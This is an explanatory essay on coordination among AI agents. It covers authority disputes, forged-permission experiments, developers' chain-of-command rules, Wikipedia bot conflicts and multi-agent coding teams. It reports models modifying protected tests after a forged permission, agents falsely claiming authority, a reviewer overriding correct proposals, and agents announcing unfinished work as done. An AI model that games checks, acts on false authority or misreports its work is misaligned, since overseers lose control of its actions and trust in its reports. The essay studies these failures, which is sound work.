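The evidence gate can use a program because "beyond 90 degrees" is a numerical limit. Suppose the surgeon had instead written "nothing strenuous". A doesn't consider climbing stairs strenuous, but B does. Since B may overrule only strenuous plans, they also disagree about whether B has any say over the stairs. If B decides what counts as strenuous, it can overrule any plan it is willing to call strenuous, and if A decides, B's review is only advice.

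Conciliating about the boundary may not settle it. If A has a credence of 0.2 that stairs count as strenuous and B has 0.8, the average is 0.5, which favours neither answer. Each agent also has a reason to exaggerate, because the winner controls the plan. As with conciliation applied to itself, it is easier to set the procedure before anyone knows whom it will favour.

Courts have the same problem and usually rule on their own authority. The International Court of Justice settles disputes about its own jurisdiction under Article 36 of its Statute. This avoids deadlock, but it leaves the question to the body whose power is at stake. The United Nations' model law on commercial arbitration also lets private arbitrators rule on their own jurisdiction, but it adds a check. If they make a preliminary ruling that they have jurisdiction, a party that objects has 30 days to ask an ordinary court to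 decide. The arbitrators may continue the case in the meantime.

That check works because the ordinary court has the last word. In 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow a judgment of the European Court of Justice on the European Central Bank's bond purchases, holding that the European court had exceeded its powers. Each court claimed the final say on where those powers ended, and no court stood above both. The purchases continued after the German parliament accepted the bank's explanation of them, so the dispute passed without settling which court had the final say. Two agents that share a calendar could not count on a third party to defuse a dispute like this.

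Letting B decide the limits of its own authority would be riskier than letting a court do so. Judges give public reasons and normally have no stake in the case, whereas B has already formed a view about the exercises. Mistral's record is also a reason for concern, since a reviewer that replaces all 48 correct proposals may well decide that every plan falls within its powers.

The simplest alternative is for the hospital to set a fixed default, where A's plan stands unless a program can verify a violation. The gate works this way. The rule is stable, and B gains nothing by stretching the meaning of "strenuous". But a plan can be harmful in ways that no program can check, and A would have a reason to describe its plans in words instead of numbers.

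The default could instead favour whichever course is easier to undo. Suppose the patient loses 1 point if she skips the stairs for a day when they would have been safe, and 9 if she climbs them when they are unsafe. If p is the probability that the stairs are unsafe, she should skip them when 9p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 0.1. "No stairs while the agents disagree" is then a good rule as long as more than one in ten of B's objections is right. However, the rule also lets B stop any exercise by objecting to it. If B objects to everything, the share of justified objections may fall below one in ten, in which case the hospital should reverse the default. It can find this out only by recording how often B's objections are right.

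A third agent, C, could act as arbiter. C would need to rule on every dispute about the boundary, or A and B would start to argue about which disputes belonged to C. It would ideally judge only whether stairs are strenuous, without learning which plan each agent prefers. It should also run on a different model from B, because a copy of B would probably agree with B. One advantage of an arbiter over a default is that its rulings can accumulate. Once C rules that stairs count as strenuous, the hospital can add stairs to a list, and a program can settle the next case.

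A and B could also escalate to the surgeon, who assigned their domains and can redraw them. Ali suggests, without having tested it, that a reviewer might act alone on violations it can prove and send matters of judgement to a vote, a person or a more demanding procedure. The agents would still need a default while the surgeon is in theatre, because the patient will either climb the stairs or not in the meantime. Escalation also depends on agents choosing to ask. Neither of Ali's models escalated in any of its 144 reviews, although they may have had no good reason to, since the task gave them all the figures they needed.

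### False claims of authority

An agent that can't gain by exaggerating its opinion can still gain by lying about who owns a decision. For example, A could falsely tell B that the surgeon has transferred control of the calendar to A. If B defers, A can move the session to the evening without misreporting anything about physiotherapy.

B should not simply take A's word for it. Suppose B thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the surgeon has made such a transfer. If she has, A will certainly mention it. If she hasn't, A claims it anyway with probability f. Once B has heard the claim, its credence that the transfer happened should be

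0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98f).

If f is 5 per cent, this is only 0.29. To be 95 per cent sure, B would need to believe that A lies in this way only about once in a thousand opportunities. When transfers are rare, B can rely on A's word only if A is very trustworthy, so it is usually easier to ask the surgeon.

In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) tested how three recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, respond to such claims. Each model worked on seven software repair tasks. Every task contained a real fault and a test that no correct repair could pass, and the instructions forbade changing the tests. An agent could therefore fix the fault and report the contradiction, but could make the test pass only by breaking a rule.

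Zhang varied what else the agent was told. In one condition it was told nothing about permission or about other agents. In another it learnt that a different agent had changed the test and nobody had objected. In a third it learnt that a different agent had changed the test and someone had reversed the change. In the last it received a forged message granting permission. The original prohibition stayed in force throughout, so an agent that accepted the forged permission made a mistake.

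No agent changed a protected test in any of the 104 runs that included a report of another agent's behaviour. The forged permission led to three changes in 52 runs. Sol made two in its seven runs with one combination of instructions and tools, and none in its other 11 runs. Gemini made one in its five runs with another combination, which it undid on its next turn, and none in its other nine runs. Fable made none in its 20 runs.

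Three cases are too few to establish a rate for any model. If the three changes had fallen at random among the 156 runs, all three would have been in forged-permission runs about 4 per cent of the time, and even that figure depends on treating repeated runs on the same seven tasks as independent. But the pattern is plausible, because an agent apparently learns something about its own domain from a grant of permission, whereas a report of what a colleague did is only information about the colleague.

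The stricter of Zhang's two sets of instructions also warned agents that a colleague's conduct gave them no permission, which may have helped. The other set had no such warning, but no agent copied its colleague in the 30 runs that combined that set with news of a colleague's conduct. The models gave different explanations. Fable typically pointed out that the claimed permission didn't come from a source that could lift the restriction, and Gemini tended to treat it as a trick. Sol mostly ignored what its colleagues had done but weighed the forged permission against the prohibition.

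Sol's tools may have mattered as well as its judgement. When Sol could change files only through a narrow set of tools, it seriously considered the forbidden change in one of seven forged-permission runs and didn't make it. With general-purpose tools, it seriously considered the change in five of seven runs and made it in two. The general-purpose tools gave Sol more abilities of every kind, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of convenience.

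The same study gives better evidence than Ali's on whether agents will escalate. Under the strict instructions, Fable referred the problem to a human in all 53 runs. Sol did so in 10 of 53, and in none of the 14 with a forged permission. One question to the supposed author would have exposed the forgery. Under the other instructions, which told agents to stop if they found a faulty test, Fable escalated in only 6 of 28 runs. An operator that relies on escalation therefore has to write it into the instructions and check that each model does it.

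Zhang also put three agents on a shared message board and planted no false claims. When one agent reported the contradiction, the others usually treated the report as evidence to check and inspected the code themselves before agreeing. Teams of three different models found the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, and teams of three Sols in 14 of 21. Zhang didn't test what happens when one agent urges the others to break the rule, which would have been closer to A's lie about the calendar.

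### Instructions and information

Developers have written rules about which messages an agent should obey. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It lists three kinds of principal, whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Claude should be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous to it, but it need not follow their instructions, and it may be suspicious of them if they show ill intent.

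An agent can still be a principal if it has the right role. Suppose A and B are both copies of Claude, and A, which is coordinating the patient's care, hands the calendar to B as its subagent. A is then B's operator or user, so B should give weight to A's instructions. When B reports back, its report is what Anthropic calls a conversational input, like a document or a search result, and A should treat any instructions in it "as information rather than as commands". If B writes "move the painkillers to noon", A should consider why B wants that and decide for itself. If the hospital had set up the two agents side by side, neither would be the other's principal, and neither would have to follow the other's orders.

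Under these rules, a reviewer's verdict is only information unless a principal has made it binding. In Ali's experiment, likewise, the rule determined what a recommendation could do, not the reviewer. Under the constitution, Claude should also doubt unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If Anthropic really asks it to pause or stop, Claude should comply and voice any disagreement, because stopping is rarely harmful and the power to stop a model is an important safety mechanism. Anthropic admits that roles in systems with many agents can be ambiguous and expects to give more detailed guidance.

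OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, also from OpenAI, describes its core, the chain of command, as "a framework for deciding which instructions should apply in a given situation". *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the commentator thezvi, reported that the first version, from 2024, ranked the platform first, then the developer, the user and the tool. Models were to treat instructions inside quoted text or a tool's output as information.

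The current version dates from 29 October 2026, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. thezvi compared it with the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". Another agent's message that arrives as a tool's output therefore presumably still carries no authority of its own. When two instructions have equal authority, the later one prevails. This is a reasonable way to let users change their minds, but it would work badly for A and B if they had equal authority over the calendar, because each would want to give the last instruction.

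Two of OpenAI's rules apply to partitions. One, a new note, is that a model should not get round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, so an agent without access to the calendar should not persuade another agent to make the change. The other concerns scope, and Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* illustrates it with a model that books a business trip to London under a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. The model must not exceed those limits even if doing so would serve the user. By the same principle, A should leave B's calendar alone even when A is sure that the patient would be better off in the evening.

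These documents describe what the companies want, but Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Sol's two mistakes in Zhang's runs suggest how a model might fail. Both times, it acted on a claim of authority that its standing instructions gave it no reason to accept.

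An operator can rely less on the agents' judgement by recording the domains in software that the agents can read but not edit. B can then look up who owns the calendar, and if only the surgeon's account can transfer it, the software will reject A's changes whatever A has told B. A could still ask B to make the change, or mislead the surgeon into transferring the calendar. The hospital would also have to protect the surgeon's account, because anyone with access to it could change every domain.

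## Agents sharing one workspace: Wikipedia bots and coding agents

Agents that edit the same encyclopedia or computer program make thousands of small decisions, too many to list with an owner for each, as a hospital can do for the calendar and the painkillers. Any agent can also change what another has just written. Wikipedia's volunteers have dealt with this problem for two decades. They run bots, simple programs that make repetitive edits such as correcting links or removing vandalism. In 2014 bots made about 15 per cent of all edits across Wikipedia's language editions.

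*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) examined every edit to 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010, looking for reverts, which undo somebody's change by restoring an earlier version of the page. Over the ten years, bots on English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, compared with 3 reverts per human. The average for bots was 24 on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese. Bots edit far more than people do, and reverts made up a smaller share of their edits. But bots were more likely to answer a revert with another revert, typically about a month later, so an exchange between two bots could last for years.

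The researchers thought these disagreements probably arose because volunteers created bots individually and had no formal way to coordinate with other owners. Most of the reverts involved bots that maintained links between language editions, which had slightly different rules for naming articles.

### When a revert is routine

Geiger and Halfaker (2017) reached a different conclusion in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. They found 561,936 cases in which one bot reverted another in an article, across seven language editions up to the end of 2016. In 94 per cent of these cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on that page. Half of the reverts came more than two months after the original edit. They then read the edits and related discussions to find out what the bots had been doing.

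One case began when an editor added spaces around the dash in the title "Japan–United States relations". Some older titles now redirected to the previous title, which redirected to the new one, so a bot called Xqbot pointed them straight to the new title. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot pointed the older titles back to the unspaced title. This counts as a revert because DarknessBot restored an earlier version of each page. But the two bots ran the same code and followed the same rule, and only the human editors differed over the title.

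Repairing redirects and maintaining links between languages accounted for 95.8 per cent of the reverts in articles. In twenty days in March 2013, the bot Addbot reverted other bots 146,614 times while removing links from articles that a central database now supplied. Geiger and Halfaker estimate that about 0.5 per cent of the reverts in articles, and at most 4 per cent, were real conflicts between bots.

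These estimates rely heavily on the short descriptions that bots attach to their edits. The descriptions can be wrong, although the researchers checked samples by hand. Their data also include the clean-up of 2013, so routine work may have made up a smaller share in the earlier study's period. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed pairs of bots over time, while Geiger and Halfaker counted how often a pair reverted each other on the same page. Two bots that update each other's old links on different pages can look like rivals in the first study's count but not in the second's. The reanalysis is therefore better evidence of how often bots contested an article.

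### Approval for each task

Bot owners had a formal way to coordinate. English Wikipedia has had a Bot Approvals Group in some form since 2004, and a bot may not edit articles until the group approves it for a specific task. Any editor can raise objections, which the bot's operator has to answer. The group can withdraw its approval, and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its task. Addbot's owner applied separately for permission to remove the language links, although the group had already considered 31 other tasks for the same bot.

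This procedure gives each bot a domain, defined by a kind of edit rather than a set of pages. People discuss the task in advance, and the bot then carries it out without consulting other bots. The partition isn't strict, since the group may approve several bots for the same task. This does no harm when the task is to repair redirects, because every bot would make the same correction. The five agents that could each send the patient a warning were more dangerous because they could judge the same warning differently.

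Dividing work by kind of edit fails when two tasks require opposite changes to the same text. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote each link in a long form that repeated the article's name. FrescoBot shortened links of that form. From April 2010 to October 2012, the bots undid each other's work 41 times. Their developers didn't fundamentally disagree about how the links should look. The bots' tasks overlapped, which was easy to fix once somebody noticed.

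Other conflicts came from missing information or faulty code. In 2009 an administrator told Cydebot to move articles about Super Nintendo games into a category with a longer name, but forgot to remove an old instruction that sent articles the other way. RussBot followed the old instruction and moved them back. In 2016 Cyberbot II was supposed to repair references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of them in edits it described as rescuing sources. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, Cyberbot II deleted the text again, and the two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages.

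Mathbot was also the subject of a real disagreement among people. Its developer wanted its lists to include links to redirects and to pages that distinguish between similar titles, because mathematicians found a complete index useful. Other editors objected that Wikipedia's guidelines discouraged such links. The two sides argued for two months and wrote about 17,500 words before agreeing that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in the public lists and keep complete lists on the mathematics editors' own pages. Because they divided the lists this way, neither side had to change its mind about what made a good index.

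It isn't certain that approval kept conflict rare, because there was no comparable Wikipedia without it. People also had to intervene in all of these cases, since the bots could not detect that they were repeating the same edits.

### Two coding agents and one program

Unlike Wikipedia's bots, language-model agents can tell each other their plans. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps when two agents change the same software. Each of its 652 tasks, based on 12 open-source libraries, gives two agents different features to add. Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and works on its own copy of the code, but it can message the other agent at any time. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

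The researchers checked that each pair of features could exist in the same program, so the agents never had to choose between them. But the features usually affected overlapping code, and in 77 per cent of tasks the researchers' separate solutions conflicted. The table compares pairs of agents with a single agent that had to add both features.

| Model | One agent | Two agents without messages | Two agents with messages |
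|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 27% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 15% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 3% | 5% |

GPT-5 completed 315 tasks when working alone but 183 when working in pairs that could talk. In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, teams of two succeeded 68.6 per cent of the time, teams of three 46.5 per cent and teams of four 30 per cent.

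Khatua and colleagues call this the curse of coordination and blame it on the agents' poor social skills. The comparison also reflects a difference in information, because a single agent knows both features and sees every change it has made, whereas each member of a pair has to rely on messages to learn about the other's half of the work. Two excellent programmers who couldn't look at each other's code might also do worse than one. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones may lose less by working in pairs.

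### What talking repaired

Messages did help agents avoid editing the same lines. When the researchers merged the code with a standard tool, without further repairs, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 20 per cent of tasks if they could talk and 14 per cent if they couldn't. The researchers then used a simple procedure that kept both agents' versions wherever they clashed, and the success rate rose to about 27 per cent for both kinds of pair. The agents had spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, largely to prevent clashes that a program could repair afterwards.

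In one failure, two agents had to extend a function that sorts items into groups, for example users by city. The first agent had to add an option, off by default, to treat "CA" and "ca" as different groups. The second had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages, totalling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. To avoid a clash, the second agent included the first agent's option in its own version, but reported that the option was on by default. The first agent had already given the correct setting, and neither noticed the difference.

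Here the work was divided by feature, and the agents had to agree through discussion on how the features would fit together. The line of code that both features needed was a spillover. The agents treated it as a question of who would edit which part of the code, and neglected to agree on what the line should do.

The researchers read 50 failed attempts and classified the causes. In 42 per cent, an agent had explained what it was doing and its partner acted as if it hadn't. In 32 per cent, an agent didn't do what it had promised, or made a promise that its partner couldn't check. In the remaining 26 per cent, the agents failed to communicate, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered. None of these categories is a disagreement about what the software should do. Because the researchers looked for these causes only in failures, the percentages don't show how often successful pairs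 made the same mistakes.

Sending more messages would therefore be a poor remedy. An agent could instead send its partner the exact line of code it has written, so that the partner can compare it with its own version. Khatua and colleagues recommend commitments of this kind, and also recommend checking the combined code before either agent declares the work safe.

### Conventions that agents adopt themselves

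Some successful pairs divided the work further without a supervisor. They agreed who would handle which part, reserved particular lines for each agent, or had one agent propose complete alternatives for the other to choose from. An agreement worked better when both agents confirmed it, because a partner can easily miss an announcement.

Khatua and colleagues describe these habits as spontaneous but rare. At least one was not entirely spontaneous, because the study's standard instructions told agents to divide files into separate ranges of lines. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents left to themselves had adopted conventions about ownership, holds and vetoes, which sometimes broke down.

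### Equal agents and a shared lock

Cursor, a company that makes programming software, tried something similar with larger teams. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how the company had hundreds of agents build a web browser. In the first version of the system, all agents had equal status and used a shared file to see what the others were doing and to claim tasks. Before changing this file, an agent was supposed to take a lock, which prevents other agents from changing the file until the agent releases it.

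Agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it or changed the file without taking it. Twenty agents together did about as much work as two or three would have done without waiting. This can happen because only one agent can hold the lock at once. If each agent needs it for a fraction f of its working time, the team can do at most 1/f times the work of one agent, however many agents join. Cursor's figures would fit agents that held the lock for between a third and a half of their working time, which would limit the team to the work of two or three agents.

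Cursor then removed the lock and let an agent write to the file only if it hadn't changed since that agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents chose small, safe tasks and avoided difficult ones. The file recorded who had claimed a task, but nothing required any agent to claim a hard one. Goodin's swimmer would be in the same danger on a beach that had no assigned lifeguard and relied on someone volunteering.

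### Planners and workers

Cursor's solution was to give agents different roles. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that this took several attempts. In one version, a planner wrote a plan, an executor handed out tasks, workers completed them, and a judge decided whether to start another round. This got rid of many of the earlier problems, but the other agents had to wait for the slowest worker. Cursor next let the executor do the planning as well. The executor then had so many jobs that it sometimes stopped handing out tasks, did the work itself, or announced too early that the project was finished.

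In the final version, one planner owns the whole project and writes no code. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which owns that part and may divide it again. Each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code. Workers don't communicate directly, so information passes between them only through planners and the code. When a worker finishes, the system sends a report to the planner that requested the task. The report includes the result, problems and unexpected findings, so the planner can change its plan, but the planner still decides alone.

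During a week-long run, the system made about 1,000 changes to the code per hour at its peak. This run had no integrator, an agent that Cursor had originally assigned to check all work before it entered the shared code. The integrator could stop a bad change, but hundreds of workers had to wait for its approval.

Cursor also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors. Under that rule, one small mistake could stop the whole team, because many workers left their own tasks to fix it at once and undid each other's repairs. Allowing a small number of errors let workers carry on and trust that whoever was responsible would fix the fault. Occasionally two agents still rewrote the same code, and Cursor accepted that too. As a result, the shared code is rarely free of errors, and Lin thinks an agent should regularly take a copy and clean it up before release.

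The equal agents lacked clear responsibility, and in the later teams a mistake in one part of the code could stop work on all the other parts. Few of these problems involved disagreement between agents about the browser.

Cursor's account is a developer's report, not a controlled experiment. The company changed its models and instructions during the project as well as the roles, so the improvement may not have come only from using planners and workers. The number of changes per hour is also a poor measure of the quality of the browser, which Cursor never intended for outside use. Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026) offered paying customers agents based on this research, so the company had a product to promote.

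### Sixteen agents and one compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic experiment that had no planners. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into instructions a computer can run. The agents chose their own tasks, usually the next most obvious problem, and could not message each other. They shared the code and progress notes, which Carlini told them to keep up to date.

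An agent claimed a task by adding a small file, named after the task, to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same one, the software that combined their changes made the second agent choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its work with the other agents' work and deleted the file. After two weeks and just under $20,000 in computing costs, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler that could compile Linux, an operating system with a very large code base. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, an expert on compilers, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

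Carlini's agents used locks too, so locks alone can't explain Cursor's trouble. At Cursor, all the agents had to wait for a single lock on the shared file. In Carlini's system, each task had its own lock, so an agent that forgot to remove one would have blocked only that task. Carlini's agents also had plenty of separate tasks, because the compiler initially failed hundreds of independent tests and each agent could work on a different failure. These differences are only a plausible explanation, because the two teams used different models for different projects and neither tried the other's arrangement.

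The agents could no longer divide the work once they began to compile the kernel, the core of Linux. Compiling it was a single pass-or-fail test, so they had no separate failures to choose from. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, which made sixteen agents no more useful than one. They didn't disagree about what to do, so discussing it could at best have led fifteen of them to stop.

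Carlini restored the division using GCC, a compiler already known to work. In each test, GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler handled the rest. If the kernel then failed, the problem had to be in the new compiler's share, and the agent could narrow it down by passing more of those files to GCC. Suppose ten files trigger bugs and each agent's compiler handles a random tenth of the kernel. Each agent will get one of the ten files on average, and any two agents will have one in common only about 10 per cent of the time, so the agents could work in parallel again without communicating.

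This method divides the kernel by file, so it misses faults that arise only when two files are combined, and Carlini needed another technique to find those pairs. Towards the end of the project, new features also often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests to stop agents from submitting changes that did so. Cursor had moved in the opposite direction and tolerated errors, perhaps because a strict rule holds up more work when hundreds of agents share the code. Even with the tests, Carlini couldn't remove all the compiler's limitations, because further changes kept breaking what already worked.

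Carlini's report, like Cursor's, doesn't describe a controlled experiment. He didn't compare his parallel agents with one agent on the same budget or with a team that had a planner, so it isn't clear how much they gained by working in parallel or what they lost by not communicating.

The agents in all of these coding teams were working towards the project's success. A dishonest agent could have kept others away from a task by claiming it and never finishing it, or reported work it hadn't done, as some agents in CooperBench did by mistake. Tests guard against false reports because they check the code itself. An operator could prevent agents from hoarding tasks by making claims expire after a fixed time, but an honest agent might then lose a difficult task before finishing it.
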